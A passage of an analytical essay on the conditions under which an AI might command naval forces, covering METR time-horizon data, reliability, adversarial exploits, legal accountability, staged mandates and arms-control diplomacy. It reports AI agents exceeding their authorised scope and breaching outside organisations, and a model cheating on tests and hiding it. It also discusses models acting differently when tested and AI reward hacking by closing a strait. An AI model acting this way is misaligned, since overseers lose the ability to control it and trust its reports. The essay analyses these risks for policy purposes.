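According to Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the 50 per cent horizon rose from four minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, although METR's margin of error for Opus ran from 5 to 66 hours. In November METR published results from a set of longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the newest models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

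A navy would want at least the stricter standard of 80 per cent. In METR's original 2025 study, the 80 per cent horizon was about a fifth of the 50 per cent one. If that ratio still holds, and the working week refers to the 50 per cent horizon, the best models can now complete tasks of about one working day at 80 per cent reliability. Six months contain about 130 working days, so the horizon would have to double seven times to reach that length, which would take until the end of 2028 at the current rate. This crude extrapolation suggests that the length of a campaign alone may soon stop being an obstacle.

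Reliability is a more serious problem, because a commander who fails at one job in five is a bad commander. Suppose a six-month campaign consists of 26 week-long jobs, and the AI does each one properly 80 per cent of the time. The chance that it gets all 26 right is 0.3 per cent. At 99 per cent reliability the chance rises to 77 per cent, but METR doesn't measure a 99 per cent horizon, because that would take many more tasks, and very short ones. Human admirals have bad weeks too, and fleets recover from them, so the AI shouldn't need a perfect record. A fair test would compare its worst weeks with a human admiral's.

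METR's tasks are also much tidier than war. Each is self-contained, with a clear definition of success that software can check. METR reports that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the work as a whole. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new AI evaluations in the November tests, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Lee points out that in real work, goals may change and people may disagree afterwards about whether the job was done well. Both can happen when a commander has to keep a strait open without starting a wider war.

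It isn't obvious whether a campaign is one long task or many short ones. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Thirty convoys in thirty days might likewise be a one-day task done thirty times, but only if nothing that happens on the third day affects the twentieth. Earlier days will affect later ones if the enemy lays mines and learns the convoys' habits.

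A navy could test all this without giving the AI any authority. It could run the software beside a human admiral through several long exercises, record the orders it would have given, and ask judges to compare both sets of orders without knowing which were the admiral's. Such a trial wouldn't show what the AI's orders would have led to, so at some point the AI would have to direct real ships in an exercise. No military seems to have published a trial of either kind lasting months.

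### Staying within authority

In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing went outside their test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its own models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. In September Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging, according to Blycha and colleagues, that the company had developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards.

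The people who built these systems had strong reasons to keep them within their limits, and knew them better than any navy would. The shelved release shows that a company can find the problem beforehand and act on it. But this condition was not met in late 2026, according to the laboratories' own accounts.

A system can also obey its limits and still cheat at its task. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that METR caught the model exploiting bugs in the test, extracting hidden solutions and trying to hide what it had done. The cheating made the model's time horizon almost meaningless, because estimates ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 depending on how METR scored the cheating. If a navy rewarded an AI admiral for the share of merchant ships that got through a strait unharmed, the AI could raise its score by closing the strait whenever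 it expected an attack.

Testers would therefore need a great many trials in which breaking a limit is the easiest way to win. By a statistical rule of thumb, an AI that breaks no limits in 300 trials could still have a true violation rate as high as 1 per cent. At that rate, an AI that issued 2,000 orders in a campaign would exceed its authority about 20 times. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a violation, which a navy could run only in simulation.

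Even 30,000 trials without a failure would leave some doubt, because a model that recognised the tests might behave differently at sea. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so openly, since this suggests that monitoring would catch worse behaviour. It warned that later models that misbehaved much less might have learned to avoid detection. A navy would have to disguise some trials as ordinary duty and let outsiders examine the model's reasoning as well as the orders it gives, and it is unclear whether that would be enough.

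### An enemy who adapts

Test tasks stay the same while a model works on them, but an enemy looks for whatever the model does badly. The clearest demonstration is *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), in which Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to exploit KataGo, which plays the board game Go better than any human. Ordinary amateurs could beat their program, but it won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo by luring KataGo into a kind of position it misjudged. A strong amateur then learned the trick and used it to beat KataGo himself.

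Language models may have similar blind spots. METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, for an average success rate of about half. An enemy who discovered which tasks an AI always fails could repeatedly create situations that require them, and the AI would then perform much worse than its average.

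Human commanders also fail to foresee some threats, but they can change their plans quickly when surprised, and an AI commander would have to be able to do the same. In July 1987 the US Navy began escorting Kuwaiti tankers through the Persian Gulf, prepared mainly for missiles and fast boats. On the first convoy, the tanker *Bridgeton* hit an Iranian mine. Within hours, the officers changed their plan and put the warships behind the damaged tanker, because its thick hull could better survive another mine.

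Navies have fought only a few campaigns to protect shipping since 1945, too few for anyone to estimate an AI's chance of success. Those campaigns also differ: the drones and ballistic missiles fired at ships in the Red Sea from late 2023 had little in common with the mines of 1987. The best substitute is a well-paid hostile team with a copy of the software, several months to find its weaknesses and a bonus for winning. The team's results in its last week would matter more than its average, and it would have to start again whenever the supplier updated the model. No published test of an AI commander comes close to this.

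### Someone to answer for every order

However well the AI did in these tests, someone would still have to be legally responsible for its orders. Blycha and colleagues propose a register in which every AI agent belongs to one or more identified legal persons. Each agent would carry a machine-readable legal instrument, and software would check its actions against that instrument in real time. Revoking the agent's authority would work as a "legal kill switch". In the strait, a destroyer's computer could reject any order that didn't trace back to an officer whose authority was still valid.

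That would solve the problem of the correctly signed order that no officer authorised. But an officer could be named in the register without having known about the order. An auditor could test for this by picking a hundred orders from an exercise and asking the officer responsible for each what they knew before it took effect and whether they could have stopped it. If officers first heard of many of the orders from the auditor, the register would only identify people to blame. Blycha and colleagues list defence use among the limits of their design.

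Existing law probably allows an AI to command under a mandate short and narrow enough for an officer to judge in advance, but an AI admiral with no officer above it would require new rules on attacks and on responsible command. Any party to the First Additional Protocol can propose an amendment, but it would bind only the states that accepted it, and customary law would also have to change. A treaty on war torts could make the state pay for the AI's violations, but compensation wouldn't replace weighing the harm before an attack. No state appears to have proposed such changes.

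### AI that refuses unlawful orders

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI agents in high-stakes roles such as government should be designed to refuse illegal orders and to be loyal to the people they work for only within the law. Otherwise, the paper warns, governments could staff themselves with "AI henchmen" that would carry out unlawful orders more readily than human officials do. It argues that suing the government afterwards would probably not prevent this, because immunity often protects states and their officials.

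O'Keefe and colleagues argue that current models can already read laws and reason about them with some reliability, so engineers would not have to translate each law into code, as earlier scholars assumed. They add that future agents could consult lawyers in hard cases. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that before governments give agents power, they should verify that the agents will obey the law even when someone instructs them not to.

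An AI admiral of this kind would refuse to commit obvious crimes, but it would be less useful in the cases that trouble military lawyers most. Reasonable commanders could disagree about the noon attack on the fish market, so an AI could order it without breaking the law. A government that wanted fewer such attacks would have to set a stricter limit itself.

O'Keefe and colleagues also want the law to impose duties directly on AI agents. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), which examines the proposal, traces it to the law of agency. An agent who acts for someone else has a separate duty to obey the law, so that employers can't profit by getting others to break it.

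Imposing legal duties on command software could help prosecutors convict commanders, which would be more useful than trying to punish the software. Command responsibility normally fails when software gives an unlawful order, because no subordinate has committed a crime. If the law treated the software's breach of duty as a subordinate's offence, a prosecutor could charge a commander who ignored it. However, war crimes require intent, and *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) observes that concepts such as intent don't carry over to AI in a straightforward way. Legislators would therefore have to define the offence by what the software did and what its records contained.

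### Permission that runs out

A legislature that authorised an AI commander would need to state what the commander may do, where and for how long. The end date matters a great deal. In September 2001 Congress authorised force against those responsible for the September 11 attacks, in a single sentence of about 60 words with no expiry. Presidents of both parties were still relying on it twenty years later, against groups that hadn't existed in 2001. If an AI commander's mandate lapsed every 90 days, its supporters would have to win a new vote each time to keep it, rather than its opponents having to win one to end it.

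The legislature's power to recall the AI is worth testing as well as writing into law. An official could withdraw the AI's authority without warning in the middle of an exercise and leave the human staff to run the fleet for a week. If the convoys stopped, the legislature could not use that power in practice. A navy would need to repeat the drill every year because officers lose skills they don't use.

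No legislature is known to have authorised an AI to command forces, and in 2026 Congress was moving toward restricting autonomous weapons. The Senate committee's draft would require that a person be able to supervise and stop such a weapon.

### Fourteen days in the strait

A navy that wanted to test these conditions in practice could widen the AI's authority in stages and stop whenever the results were bad.

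| Stage | What the AI may order | What would justify going further |
|---|---|---|
| Logistics | Fuel, spare parts and repairs | Ships at least as ready as under human planners, and no order outside its authority |
| Defence | Movements of escorts, and fire at incoming weapons | Several completed mandates, and good results against a hostile team |
| Limited offence | Attacks within hours on targets that an officer has approved | New law, because the next step is an AI that chooses its own targets and aims |

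Annett and Giordano propose a related scheme that pairs each of five levels of autonomy with a form of human involvement. They would require validation before deployment and limits set by doctrine at the highest level. A commander in their scheme would lower the level when the risk rose.

Success at one stage is weak evidence of success at the next. METR expects time horizons in different kinds of work to differ by several orders of magnitude, so an AI that keeps the fleet supplied with fuel may be hopeless at dealing with minefields. A navy that has spent years and billions reaching the second stage will also be reluctant to conclude that it should stop there.

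Suppose the government authorises the defence stage for the fleet in the strait. The mandate, with invented terms, might look like this:

| Part | Terms |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Bring merchant ships through without giving the other side a reason to widen the war |
| Who answers | The admiral, or her named deputy while she sleeps; either can cancel any order |
| Powers | Move six frigates within a marked area; fire at missiles, drones and uncrewed boats that approach a convoy |
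| Limits | No fire at land or at vessels with people aboard; no entry into waters that the other state claims; 40 per cent of missiles kept in reserve |
| What ends it | Fourteen days; the opening of ceasefire talks; the admiral's word; any order outside the limits; any change to the software |

The terms also need to let the frigates finish shooting down what is already in the air if the mandate ends during an attack. If the link to the admiral fails for ten minutes, authority should pass to the senior captain at sea, so that the AI still has a superior when the radio is jammed.

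Whoever writes the mandate has to express each goal as a constraint or a weight. Annett and Giordano's plan for building a commander's intent into software uses both. An AI can trade one weighted goal against another. If sparing a harbour counts for 50 points and sinking a minelayer for 60, it will shell the harbour to sink the minelayer. A constraint against shelling the harbour would prevent this, but it would also protect any minelayer that hid there. The invented mandate uses constraints for anything that could widen the war and weights for the rest. In Breaking Defense, Annett and Giordano write that command authority would then include setting the constraints and the conditions for changing them. So an officer, not a contractor's engineers, should choose the constraints and weights and answer for them.

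The enemy adapts quickly. Each frigate carries 40 missiles, 240 in all, and the AI can use the 144 that aren't held in reserve. It fires two at each drone, so it has enough for 72. The enemy sends 24 cheap drones a day, and after three days the AI reaches its limit and has to ask the admiral what to do. She could release some of the reserve, order the frigates to use their guns, or ask the government to suspend the convoys. Because of the limit, the people who should decide how much the strait is worth can do so while they still have options.

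On the ninth day, the other side puts one sailor in each of its attack boats because it has noticed that the frigates never fire at crewed boats. The AI can't fire at them, and two minutes isn't long enough for the admiral to consider each boat. She returns decisions about boats to the captains, who can fire in self-defence. The rest of the AI's mandate continues.

If the fourteen days went well, the navy would have learned that an AI could direct a defence with narrow orders and an alert admiral above it, but almost nothing about whether the AI could do the admiral's job. That is because she did the hardest parts herself. She wrote the limits, noticed that they had become a weakness and changed them.

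### What states have agreed

The remaining condition depends on other countries. A government can observe what a rival's ships do more easily than who makes the decisions in its headquarters. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules for encounters at sea, including a ban on simulated attacks against each other's ships, and each navy could see whether the other complied. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems in *AI and International Stability* (2021). Their agreement might require drone boats to keep their distance from crewed warships, for example, or to signal that nobody is aboard. Such rules would make accidents less likely without revealing whether a person or an AI had given the orders.

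States have mostly agreed to promises that nobody can check. The United States launched a political declaration on military AI in February 2023, and more than fifty states have endorsed it, though not China or Russia. It calls for armed forces to use AI "within a responsible human chain of command and control". No other international text deals with command as directly, but the declaration is not binding.

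A separate series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, known as REAIM, has lost support. About 60 states, including the United States, endorsed a modest text in Seoul in 2024. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 states present signed the declaration, and the United States and China were not among them, according to The Straits Times' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI*. Its 20 principles include human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, and sharing information about national oversight "where consistent with national security". The information-sharing principle comes closest to a rule that other states could check, but its exception lets a state share nothing.

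Some delegates blamed the low number of signatories on tension between the United States and Europe. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma. Ukraine, which was at war, still signed, as did Britain, France, Turkey and Pakistan, according to ABC Color's *Más de 30 Estados firman un manifiesto* (2026). The text lists loss of control and escalation among the risks. Evidently, a country that expects to use military AI heavily can accept principles this general.

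The most formal talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries asked its review conference in November 2026 to open negotiations on a binding agreement on autonomous weapons, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention makes decisions by consensus, so American, Russian and Israeli opposition was enough to block the proposal.

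The conference compromised early on 21 November. Government experts will spend two years developing an instrument and will recommend whether it should be binding (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The result is better than it sounds because the experts had already reached consensus on elements of a possible instrument (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026).

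The wording has moved closer to the subject of command. Hepworth and colleagues note that the experts now speak of "context-appropriate human judgement and control" instead of meaningful human control. The new phrase is general enough to cover an officer who sets limits in advance, like the admiral with her fourteen-day mandate. It would also allow a government to declare that very little human judgement is appropriate in its context. Hepworth and colleagues suggest that agreement on words can hide large differences, giving the example of China, which publicly supported a ban on autonomous weapons in 2018 but defined them so implausibly that the ban would have covered almost nothing.

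### Those who would never accept it

Some people think no set of conditions would be enough. The Red Cross has urged states for years never to leave life-and-death decisions to machines. After the November conference, it warned that AI systems had shown they could act beyond the control of those who develop, test or use them, according to ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante* (2026). That warning is about control, which engineers may improve, so the case for "never" must rest on something else.

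Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who reported to the UN on unlawful killings, argued in 2013 that a machine has neither morality nor a life of its own to lose, and so should not have the power of life and death over people. On this view, a person whom a machine decides to kill is treated as an object, because nobody considered whether that person should live. Better performance would not resolve this objection, because even a more accurate machine would not consider that question in the sense Heyns meant.

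One objection to Heyns's principle is that an artillery shell can't consider its victims either, and the gunner who fires it may never learn who they were. Another is that if an AI admiral killed fewer civilians than a human one, following the principle would lead to more civilian deaths.

Someone decides to fire an artillery shell and can ask who it might hit. Someone also approves the AI admiral's fourteen-day mandate and can ask the same question, so an opponent who accepts artillery has little reason to reject the mandate on grounds of dignity. The comparison fails for an AI that chose its own targets for a year, because no person would have made any decision about the people it killed. Saving lives would still be a strong argument for AI command, but so far nobody has evidence that an AI admiral would do so.

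Davidovic objects to AI agents in lethal operations only under "current and foreseeable conditions". The campaign group Stop Killer Robots would ban autonomous weapons that target people or that humans can't meaningfully control, but would only restrict the others. Under its proposal, a frigate could still shoot down missiles autonomously.
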